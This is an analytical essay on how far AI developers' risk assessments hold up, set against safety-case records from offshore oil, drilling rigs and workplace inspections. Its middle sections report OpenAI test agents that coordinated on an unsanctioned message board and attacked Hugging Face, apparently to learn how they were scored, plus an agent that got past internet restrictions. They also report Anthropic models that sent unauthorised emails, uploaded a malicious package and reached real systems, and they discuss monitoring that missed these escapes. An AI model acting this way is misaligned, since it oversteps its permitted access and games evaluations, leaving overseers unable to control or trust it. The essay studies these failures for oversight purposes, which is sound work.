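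METR worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October and published two documents on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The other is the review in which METR accepted the August report's low rating but thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

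The published estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report | To mid-July 2026 | Effect of AI on its research | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, in METR's analysis | Since October 2025 | Test scores, whatever the cause | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
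| METR's overall judgement | October 2026 | Progress on well-specified tasks, whatever the cause | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Informal staff polls | October 2026 | Employees' own work with the newest model | Up to 12 times |

METR gave the staff polls very little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had answered quickly, and making a programmer 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

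Anthropic's claim may have been literally true. METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast (1 + 0.8). That is below 2, and it describes October, after Anthropic had finished training more models. But a reader who knew only that the speed-up was below 2 could not tell whether it was 1.2 or 1.9, and the difference matters to a company with a threshold at 2.

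Anthropic's claim was much easier to check than a claim such as "very low" because it included a number and a date. But it remained unsettled after 11 weeks of privileged access, since METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. There would be less room for dispute if Anthropic had stated in advance which measure would count and over what period.

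Outsiders could not have made this check. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration became clear once METR added unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of those between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The public also has to trust METR for part of its conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

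On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, which covers observed or expected acceleration. It said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Anthropic therefore did not concede METR's point about July. METR thought it plausible that the acceleration had already been large enough by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the main assessment and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The two organisations are closer on expected acceleration. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although its understanding had changed several times and it was not confident. Anthropic's forecast could be scored later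 if the company gave a probability, a date and a measure.

METR's work may have brought the declaration forward, but the dates alone don't show this. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Anthropic was evidently already working on the question.

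Other informed people had also expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it more likely that any understatement in August was an honest mistake. But Anthropic has less of an excuse because it had internal data that most other forecasters lacked.

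### Agents that acted on outside systems

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test environment attacked Hugging Face, refuting the claim that they were isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

OpenAI was still working towards safety cases that summer, so there was no published argument about this environment to compare with the attack. The company had partly discovered the risk in late May, when one of its teams noticed warning signs, but nobody escalated them. The comparison was easier in September, when an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, contradicting an assumption in the company's safety case.

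Anthropic had published more beforehand. In February it rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported that a separate Anthropic sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that month disclosed that the model had taken risky actions without human permission, including sending unauthorised emails. Anthropic did not know at the time that an early version of the same model had accessed other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test in January.

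*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes that incident and three others, all four in test environments built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of released products, as is normal in such tests. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Opus 4.7 and an internal research model attacked real targets.

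Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, so an assessor who read a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them. The January incident was found in August, and the full search covered about 481 million transcripts.

The February rating concerned catastrophes, and none occurred, so these incidents don't refute it. The models also thought they were attacking a simulation, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would knowingly sabotage a real organisation. But the incidents do undermine the assumptions that test environments contain the models and that Anthropic would notice an escape, both of which make a low rating easier to believe. Mowshowitz raises the second point against the August report, in which Anthropic again relied partly on monitoring.

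Of the four incidents, the January one most undermines the February report, because its transcript already existed when Anthropic published the rating and better monitoring could have found it. Anthropic may still have been right that a catastrophe was very unlikely, but it overestimated how much it knew about what its models were doing.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Raising the rating was reasonable even if those arguments were sound, because they depended on monitoring that had just missed four incidents. Senior staff argued on both sides, according to a review of the section that Anthropic commissioned from Claude and published.

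Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it then extended offline monitoring to most of its internal use of frontier agents. It also asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. These are real improvements, but the incidents prompted them, so they are poor evidence that the February assessment made anyone safer.

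It is still unclear which part of Anthropic's process failed. Representative Casar's office has asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, an outside testing company, saw anything unusual in these environments before 23 July. Anthropic needs better channels for reporting concerns if someone did, and better monitoring if nobody did.

### False alarms

The errors so far all understated the risk. A developer could avoid such errors by rating everything as dangerous, so a fair check has to count overestimates too.

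*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) provides some of the best evidence of a possible overestimate. It reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

Anthropic's earlier trial with Claude Opus 4 had suggested the opposite, but its participants only had to write a plan, and a good plan may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory much. The models in the laboratory trial came from about the same time as Opus 4, so the result suggests that the danger from novices was smaller than Anthropic had feared.

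The trial's result does not show that there was no danger. If half of the 153 people had AI help, and that help really doubled the share who finished from 10% to 20%, the trial would still fail to find a significant difference about 60% of the time. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might be able to use advice that a novice can't follow, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

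The trial also does not show that the safeguards were a mistake. Anthropic had adopted them as a precaution, and a precaution can be worth its cost even when the danger is unlikely. As a hypothetical example, if the safeguards cost $50 million and a biological catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, they would break even by lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. With any similar ratio of cost to damage, a sensible developer should expect most of its precautions to look unnecessary afterwards.

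A developer could use that reasoning to excuse any precaution unless it writes down how likely it thinks the danger is. If it introduces 30 separate safeguards and gives each danger a 10% chance of being real, at least one of the dangers should probably turn out to be real. If good trials later show that none was, the 10% was probably too high, because there would be only about a 4% chance of that result (0.9³⁰). The developer could then relax some of the safeguards, which also have drawbacks, such as blocking harmless questions from biologists.

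### What misuse reports can add

Trials estimate what attackers could do with a model, while misuse reports describe what some of them tried. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including fraud, surveillance, cyber operations and biology. It includes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development and six involving software for conventional weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026).

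Such cases can test a threat model. If an assessment assumes that nobody with harmful aims will ask Claude about biology, one confirmed case refutes that assumption. Case studies can also show where people got stuck and whether the AI model gave them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

Reports of misuse cases can't show how common misuse is, because they include only the cases that developers catch. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and AI Brief (2026) reports that 560 of them had used AI to write malware. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts Anthropic failed to catch. If it caught 10% of 200 malicious accounts one year and 40% of 100 the next, the number of cases in its reports would double from 20 to 40, even though the number of malicious accounts had halved.

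Trends within the banned accounts are just as hard to interpret. The share of these accounts that Anthropic classed as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more capable with AI, or Anthropic may have got better at catching the capable ones. Almost all the cases in the September report involved models less advanced than Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on the stronger models may have worked, but fewer malicious people may have had access to those models, or misuse of them may have been harder to detect.

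Misuse reports also contain little information about the harm done. Coin Insider points out that Anthropic's study of banned accounts gives no figure for financial losses from AI-assisted attacks. A banned user may already have done the damage, or may continue with another company's model.

Evidence from outside the company could help count the attacks a developer missed. If police traced 20 attacks to Claude and Anthropic had already banned the accounts behind 5 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 25%. The estimate would be rough, since the attacks police can trace are probably also the easiest for a developer to detect.

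### Errors that only the developer can disclose

Outsiders know about the filter gap and the four incidents because Anthropic disclosed them. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. A count of known errors would therefore rank Anthropic below a company that had never looked for any. Developers should get credit for looking, and a table of errors should state how many checks each company ran as well as how many failures it found. Anthropic says it published its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. If one of them finds and closes a gap, the disclosure will have reduced harm even though the February rating was wrong.

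Before publishing the report, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to internal documents, messages and code. Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether the company's models were aligned. It suggested that Anthropic could have published a less specific version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but left the incident redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it supports or undermines the new rating.

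## Accident records in industries that use safety cases

AI developers have published risk assessments for only about three years, and outsiders hear about many failures only when a developer discloses them. Some older industries have written safety cases for decades, and their companies can't hide major accidents such as an oil platform explosion. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in the 1950s in *Safety Cases* (2021). British law extended it to offshore oil in 1992 and to the railways in 1994. If safety cases prevent accidents, these industries' records should contain some evidence of it.

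Most of these records are hard to use for judging whether safety cases reduce accidents. Britain has required nuclear safety cases since 1965, so there are few earlier years of reactor operation for comparison. The railway rules took effect while the government was breaking up British Rail for privatisation, which also changed who ran the trains and maintained the track. The best-known defence case is the Nimrod aircraft accident, and a single accident can't show whether the accident rate changed. Offshore oil has the most useful record because the requirement has a clear starting date and there have been several attempts to measure its effect.

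### Offshore disasters before and after 1992

On 6 July 1988, leaking gas ignited on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to a regulator. The requirement became law in 1992, and by the end of 1995 the regulator had accepted safety cases from all the British operators.

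The simplest test of safety cases is to count disasters before and after their introduction. *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (Hopkins, 2013) reports a calculation by Robin Pitblado, a risk expert at DNV. British and Norwegian waters had two disasters in eight years: the capsize of the Alexander L. Kielland rig in 1980, which killed 123 people, and Piper Alpha. At that rate, about six more would have followed over the next 25 years, but none did. Both countries had introduced safety cases, or something similar, in the early 1990s.

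Pitblado himself says the numbers are far too small to rely on. If the risk had never changed and two disasters had happened at random over 33 years, there would be about a 6% chance that both fell in the first eight ((8/33)²). Luck therefore looks fairly unlikely, but governments usually reform safety law because of a disaster, so the years before a reform tend to look worse than the years after it, even if the reform does nothing. Piper Alpha prompted this reform. Without it, one disaster remains, and the chance of it falling in the first eight years would be 24%.

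The result also depends on what counts as a disaster. Pitblado left out the Sleipner A platform, which sank in Norway in 1991 with nobody on board. Counting it as a disaster under the new rules raises the 6% to about 15%.

In 2011 the European Commission claimed that safety cases had halved Britain's rate of major offshore accidents. It had found that the rate of deaths and injuries fell by half and assumed, without counting major accidents, that the risk of a disaster had fallen too. Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, rejects that assumption. A company can be very good at preventing falls and crushed fingers while it neglects the gas that could destroy the platform, and investigators of major accidents often find that the company had a very low injury rate.

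Gas and oil leaks are a better indicator, because a leak is often the first step towards an explosion. Hopkins notes that the more serious leaks in British waters fell by at least half after safety cases were introduced, and he concludes that the risk of a major accident probably fell somewhat. However, *The Effectiveness of Non-regulated HSE Cases in the Drilling Industry* (Ali, 2019) cites industry figures that start in 1997 and show no drop in the number of leaks until 2005. That was 13 years after the law, so the drop could be a slow effect of it, but it could easily have other causes.

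Britain introduced similar rules for chemical plants and other hazardous onshore sites in 1999. The regulator commissioned a study of the rules' effect, which was published in 2006. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) reports that the researchers found no direct evidence that the rules were reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers said they would not have expected to find any, because such accidents are so rare.

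### Other changes at the same time

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes in the same years. Offshore operators began checking their platforms straight after Piper Alpha, before the inquiry had reported. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) lists several other sets of offshore rules that Britain introduced in 1995 and 1996, covering management, fire and explosion, the design of installations and wells, and pipelines. If a company fitted better fire protection in 1996, the fire rules may have been the reason.

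Technology also changes the count. New platforms replace old ones, and automation leaves fewer people on board when something goes wrong. The price of oil can raise or lower the number of accidents. When it is high, companies drill more wells, hire less experienced crews and put off shutting down for repairs. They drill less when it is low, but may also cut maintenance.

The effect of safety cases will be no easier to isolate at AI developers. OpenAI introduced safety cases in the months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, along with new monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and a faster way to stop a job. If fewer of its agents escape in 2027, the safety cases will be only one of several possible reasons.

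### Britain, Norway and the United States

Comparing countries over the same years removes some of these problems, because the countries share an oil price and much of their technology. A group of national regulators collected offshore figures for 2007 to 2009. Norway had lower rates than the United States of deaths, loss of well control, and fires and collisions. Its rate of reported injuries was about twice as high, which Hopkins attributes to differences in reporting. He concludes that Norway controlled the risk of major accidents better.

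*Regulatory approaches* (2017), however, found that existing oil and gas figures on major incidents, spills and deaths in the United States, Britain, Norway and Australia do not show that either system is better. It called for consistent reporting in a shared database.

Even if Norway was safer, the reason might be that it had more inspectors per installation. According to Leveson (2014), in *The Next Accident Awaits*, about 100 employees of the Norwegian regulator audited and checked 105 offshore installations. In the United States, about 60 inspectors covered 3,500. Norway therefore had roughly one inspector per installation and the United States one per 58, a difference large enough to affect safety whatever documents the law requires.

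The two systems also have much in common. Since the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, American offshore operators have had to analyse their hazards and plan how to control them, which is much of what a safety case involves. According to Hopkins, the main difference is that an American regulator does not judge the analysis before the company starts work. Comparing the two countries today is therefore better evidence about the value of a regulator's judgement than about the value of writing the document.

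### A study of drilling rigs

Ali's University of Hull thesis is a rare attempt to compare accidents at the same sites before and after safety cases were introduced. It covers one national drilling company in the Middle East, which employed Ali as a safety supervisor. The country recommended safety cases but did not require them, so no regulator checked what the company wrote.

Ali compared incidents on six onshore rigs in the two years before and the two years after they got safety cases in late 2015. He also compared two offshore rigs that had used safety cases for years with a control group of four offshore rigs that had none. These few rigs had so many major accidents because his definition, taken from British law, includes losses of well control, fires and explosions that could well have killed someone, even if nobody was hurt.

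| Rigs | Major accidents | Other incidents | Major accidents per rig per year | Other incidents per rig per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six onshore rigs, before safety cases (2014–15) | 4 | 28 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| The same six rigs, with safety cases (2016–17) | 4 | 35 | 0.33 | 2.9 |
| Two offshore rigs with safety cases (2014–17) | 6 | 42 | 0.75 | 5.3 |
| Four offshore rigs without (2014–17) | 6 | 99 | 0.38 | 6.2 |

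Ali found no statistically significant difference in either comparison and concluded that the safety cases had not reduced accidents. That conclusion is too strong, because the study could hardly have detected a reduction. Even if the six onshore rigs had gone from four major accidents to none, Ali's test would have given a p-value of about 0.10, above his significance cut-off of 0.05. The count of other incidents is barely more informative, because the change from 28 to 35 is statistically compatible with anything from a fall of about 60% to slightly more than a doubling.

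The price of oil also fell by more than half between 2014 and 2016, which may have affected how heavily the rigs were used and how much the company spent on them. Ali acknowledges that crews may have started reporting incidents more honestly. If they reported 60% of incidents before 2016 and 90% afterwards, the real number of incidents fell from about 47 to 39 while the recorded number rose.

Ali also sent a questionnaire to 50 supervisors, five on each of the company's ten rigs with safety cases, and 42 completed it. Nobody on one rig replied, and Ali suspects that the rig's manager told them not to. Of the 42, 35 said the industry still needed safety cases and 27 agreed that theirs was effective at preventing major accidents. But when told the cost of a safety case, only 20 said they would encourage the managers of a new rig to get one. About two-thirds had not read all of their own rig's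 safety case, and 32 saw gaps between what it required and what the crew did.

When Ali asked the supervisors to rank four safety tools, more of them put job safety analysis first than the safety case. Job safety analysis breaks a task into steps and looks for the danger in each. The part of the safety case they used most was a chart showing which operations a crew may carry out at the same time. Most of the supervisors hadn't finished reading the safety case, but they may still have had a sensible reason to keep it, since the chart alone can prevent dangerous combinations of jobs.

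Supervisors' approval of a safety case was a poor guide to their rig's accident record. On one offshore rig in Ali's study of ten, all five supervisors considered the safety case effective and saw no gaps between it and their practice. That rig had four major accidents in four years, more than any other in the study. Across the ten rigs, Ali found no relationship between how much a crew used its safety case and how many accidents it had, though ten rigs are too few to rule one out.

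The thesis doesn't test the British system, in which a regulator can reject a safety case. The arrangement it studies is closer to that of AI developers, who mostly write and approve their own assessments. For developers, the thesis is a warning that people can value a safety case without following it, but it is only very weak evidence about whether safety cases prevent accidents.

### Leveson's objections and Wilkinson's reply

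Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster while many people were urging the country to adopt safety cases. She studied them and wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which argued against a safety case system for the United States.

Leveson's main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and may never ask how it could fail. Leveson thinks reviewers have the same bias, and that most of the published safety cases she has seen are wrong. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

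Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge the arguments they receive. She once met a European regulator whose staff accepted companies' calculations of the probability of failure because the industry had become too complex for them to understand the designs in detail. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer. An AI regulator would be in a worse position, because even the developer can't fully explain how its model works.

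Her last objection is that few objective studies have compared safety cases with the alternatives. She points out that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on detailed rules instead. So does SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which also has an excellent record.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore system as a British regulator in the 1990s, answered her paper in a review with the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He accepts that good evidence is scarce, because major accidents are rare, many things affect them, and it is hard to show that a safety case prevented an accident that never happened. But he objects to her statement that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. She gave no source for it, and he says the published North Sea data do not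 support it.

Wilkinson agrees that confirmation bias is a real danger and says this is why Britain and Australia have a regulator challenge every offshore safety case. He thinks that experienced regulators already follow most of her recommendations and that she relies too heavily on the Nimrod. He also finds her submarine comparison weak, because the Navy runs a small number of similar vessels and can write detailed rules for them, whereas dozens of companies operate oil platforms that differ in design and equipment.

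Leveson is right that people who want a costly new system should have to show that it works. But her aviation example has the same weakness as the comparisons she criticises, because aircraft differ from oil platforms in far more than their regulation. Wilkinson's defence is also weak, because if every failure shows only that someone applied the method badly, no accident could ever count against the method. Hopkins quotes two other supporters who similarly say that safety cases are effective "when properly applied". To test this claim, they would have to define proper application in advance and then count the failures among companies that meet the definition.

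Wilkinson's *Safety cases* takes the spread of safety cases to new industries as a sign of their worth. This spread is another form of approval, since governments can copy a popular policy without knowing its effect. A 2003 review of the British system, which the paper quotes at length, is better evidence. It found good support for the claim that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before preparing one. The review drew on perceived benefits, so it is not proof, but it suggests that safety cases can help companies discover hazards, which is the first link in the chain from an assessment to less harm.

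### What makes a safety case system work

Hopkins thinks a safety case system needs five things to function: a framework for managing hazards, a duty to make the case to a regulator, a competent and independent regulator, workforce involvement, and a general legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. He considers the regulator essential, and says its staff must know enough to argue with the company's experts as equals, which means paying them well. After accepting a safety case, they must also visit the site to check that the controls it describes are in place, because otherwise, he writes, the document may go unused.

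Under the general duty, if a reasonable operator would have found a hazard, a company can't defend itself by saying that no rule covered the hazard or that it took the required steps. By contrast, California's SB 53 mainly holds a company to its own safety framework, which may not mention the hazard.

Even a strong safety case system can deteriorate. Thompson and Taylor, two consultants in Aberdeen, found that the British offshore regulations had grown from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, and that a typical safety case could run to 800 or 1,000 pages. They describe a growing perception that companies write safety cases to satisfy the regulator's specialists and meet formal requirements, and they argue that documents this long are of little use to the workers on a platform. They regard it as widely accepted that writing a safety case during the design of an installation reduces risk, and they propose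 keeping safety cases but making them shorter so that the crew can use them.

A badly run safety case system might do harm as well as waste time. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. Accident figures alone aren't enough to distinguish a paperwork culture from a safety case system that works well, because both may go decades without a disaster.

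### Testing how safety cases are supposed to work

Habli and colleagues, who work at the University of York and have helped to develop safety case methods, also consider the evidence for them weak. The main earlier study, which NASA published in 2017, relied on interviews and on literature that contained very little systematic testing. They warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy" if it can't produce better evidence. They also think researchers should ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and where, when and how, rather than whether they work, because the money could always go to some other safety activity.

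They propose that researchers first write down exactly how a safety case is supposed to change what people do, and then test each step against a rival explanation. One theory might be that writing the argument forces engineers to notice contradictions and so change the design. A rival theory might be that engineers finish the design first and write the argument afterwards to justify it. Researchers could test these theories within months by observing, for example, whether the design changes after the safety case team raises a problem.

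In their worked example, some aircraft software teams would write a structured safety case, others would keep a detailed log of hazards, and others would produce the documents that an aviation standard requires. Researchers would use interviews, surveys and observation to find out which teams best understood how a software failure could endanger the aircraft. They would then count safety events caused by the software over the next five years.

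Habli and colleagues expect the effect of a clearer safety argument to depend on the system. It might make almost no difference for familiar software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, but it might reduce safety events for much newer software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground by itself. If that is right, safety cases could be more useful for AI than for oil rigs, because so little about AI is familiar. But reviewers in a new field also find it harder to notice what an argument has left out.

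Such a study can improve a theory without proving that lives were saved. It might show that safety cases change designs only when their writers expect a tough regulator to read them, or only when the design engineers respect those writers. A developer could act on either finding. Habli and colleagues admit that the full study would be expensive and that few companies would pay to do the same safety work in several ways. So they expect most progress to come from close observation of real projects, which requires companies to give researchers access.

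### Why counting catastrophes cannot settle the question for AI

The offshore record is inconclusive after decades of operation on hundreds of installations. For AI catastrophes, the numbers are much less favourable.

Suppose ten developers each operate for three years without a catastrophe, which makes 30 developer-years with no events. The highest yearly risk that is still reasonably compatible with this record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

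(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 9.5%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of years observed, gives 10%. So 30 clean developer-years cannot rule out a yearly risk of about one in ten for each developer. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 clean developer-years, or 25 years for the 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

Finding out whether an assessment process lowers the risk is harder still, because it means comparing two groups. If catastrophes happen independently at a steady yearly rate of r₁ without the process and r₂ with it, the approximate number of developer-years needed in each group is:

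developer-years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For a process that cuts the risk from 2% to 1% a year, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.03 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,350 developer-years in each group. With six developers in each group, the study would have to run for about 390 years and record about 70 catastrophes.

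A clean record is weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that the risk stays the same. A clean record with 2024 models is weak evidence about the safety of 2027 models, which will be able to do much more. Developers also use similar methods and sometimes the same outside testers, so one mistake could affect several of them at once. Ten developers therefore provide less information than ten independent cases.

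None of this shows that the risk is high, since a yearly risk of one in a million would produce the same clean record. That record isn't strong evidence that a developer's assessments work, or any evidence that they are pointless.

### Near misses and safeguard failures

Researchers can learn faster from events that happen more often. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment and is stopped before it does damage. A safeguard failure occurs when a protection does not work, whether or not anyone exploits it, as when biological filters did not run on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

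If near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, the two rates in the example become two and one a year. The same formula gives 7.84 × 3 ÷ 1², or about 24 developer-years in each group, which six developers per group could complete in four years.

However, the substitute has to be something that can lead to the catastrophe. Gas leaks can cause offshore disasters, but the accidents that crush workers' fingers mostly can't, which is why the European Commission's injury figures were a poor guide to disasters. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting how often its chatbot gives rude or mildly unsafe answers. Better training might halve that number without making it harder for an agent to escape or for a thief to steal the model. Escapes, disabled monitors and filters that fail to run are more like gas leaks, because each removes a barrier between a dangerous model and serious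 harm.

Even a well-chosen substitute may mislead if an assessment changes near misses and catastrophes by different amounts. Engineers might fix the common, simple failures and leave the rare combination of faults that would cause a disaster. Researchers should therefore record both how many events occurred and how serious each could have become. Ali did this for the drilling rigs by scoring every incident on the harm it could realistically have caused. On the six onshore rigs, the total score rose from 302 to 402 after safety cases were introduced, although Ali judged the potential harm of near misses himself.

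Reporting habits are the biggest difficulty. More honest reporting can make the record look worse while safety improves, as may have happened on the drilling rigs. The record can also look better while safety gets worse if low numbers bring bonuses or please a regulator, because people then have a reason not to report an event or to call it minor. Norway's high rate of reported injuries and low rate of deaths show how far a count of reports can differ from the harm it is supposed to measure.

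Companies can also change the number by changing what they test. Makers of self-driving cars have published how many miles their vehicles travel between "disengagements", when a person has to take over. NCC Group's *Goal based regulation* notes that this figure depends on how aggressively a company tests and which takeovers it counts as critical to safety. A car tested on quiet roads will look better than one tested in difficult traffic. An AI developer could similarly reduce its count of escapes by giving its agents easier tests.

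Counts of deaths depend less on reporting practices than counts of minor injuries do, and some AI events are similarly hard to overlook, such as an attack that another company notices. For other events, developers could agree on definitions in advance and log the events automatically. They could also test safeguards each month by sending the same number of harmless requests that the filters should block, through every route outsiders use to reach the model, and counting how many get through. That count would not depend on anyone's willingness to report a problem. It would miss failures on routes the testers didn't know about, so developers would also need staff to report failures that nobody thought to test for.

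## Comparisons between assessment processes

If a developer stopped writing risk reports, the people who write them would do other safety work. They might try to get past the filters, review code or question the engineers who run the test environments. A risk report is therefore worth writing only if it prevents more harm than that other work would have.

Suppose a developer has 12 staff-weeks to look for serious safety gaps. It would find three by using all that time on a written assessment, or five by attacking the safeguards instead. The assessment is therefore three gaps better than doing nothing but two worse than the attacks. Splitting the time may be best, because people tend to find the easiest gaps first with either method. Six weeks of assessment might find two gaps and six weeks of attacks four, for a total of six if none overlap.

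### Other uses of the same effort

A developer has at least six alternatives to a written assessment, which differ in the problems they are likely to find. One failure that illustrates these differences is that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractor platforms for 11 months.

| Alternative | What it involves | Chance of finding the filter gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A requirement that applies to every product, such as a monthly filter test on every route to a model | Very good, if the list of routes included the contractor platforms |
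| Inspections | Someone with authority arrives unannounced and checks that safeguards are running | Good, if the inspector logged in as a contractor |
| Adversarial testing | Skilled attackers try to defeat the safeguards | Good, but only with a contractor's account |
| Outside assessors | Specialists from another organisation examine the evidence and run tests | Poor, unless their task included biological safeguards |
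| Forecasting panel | Several people give probabilities for stated events, and someone scores them later | Poor, though a question about unfiltered traffic might have prompted someone to look |
| Ordinary engineering review | Engineers check one another's changes before these take effect | Good, if the reviewer knew what the setting did |

Engineering review appears to achieve a lot for little effort here, but this is a single failure judged in hindsight. A model with hidden bad goals would probably get past every fixed rule and most engineering reviews, while adversarial testers or outside assessors would have a better chance of noticing the problem. A fair comparison needs many failures, chosen by someone who doesn't favour any of the methods.

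Researchers in other fields have compared safety processes by measuring the harm that followed. They mostly compared a new process with existing practice rather than with an equally expensive alternative. But some used random selection, which avoids most of the problems with the offshore accident record.

### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that Cal/OSHA could have chosen but did not. The researchers matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, choosing the one with the most similar number of employees when several qualified.

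Selecting inspection sites at random matters because inspectors usually go where something has just gone wrong. Injuries tend to fall after a sudden rise even if nobody visits, so an ordinary inspection can seem to work when it has done nothing. Similarly, a developer that commissions an outside review after an incident, and then has few incidents the next year, could wrongly credit the review for the improvement.

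The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the controls. The published 95% confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentage reductions, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from about 8% to 40% for costs. Inspections probably helped, but their effect on the number of injuries could be small.

Levine (2012) added, in testimony to Congress under the same title, that the improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period the team studied. The researchers also looked for damage to the businesses and found none. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had not survived, compared with 5.6% of the controls. The estimate for sales was less precise, and the researchers could not rule out a loss of about 8%.

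The team took its injury counts from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs employers must keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the employer to improve them. Better records can then make an inspection that reduced injuries appear to have increased them. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after federal regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. An AI developer that invites assessors in will probably record more near misses too.

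Levine also warned about judging voluntary safety programmes by their members' records. One American programme admits only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average. Even if its methods had no effect, some firms that tried them would qualify after a lucky year, so the members would look safe. Similarly, developers that publish detailed risk reports may be the ones that would have been careful anyway.

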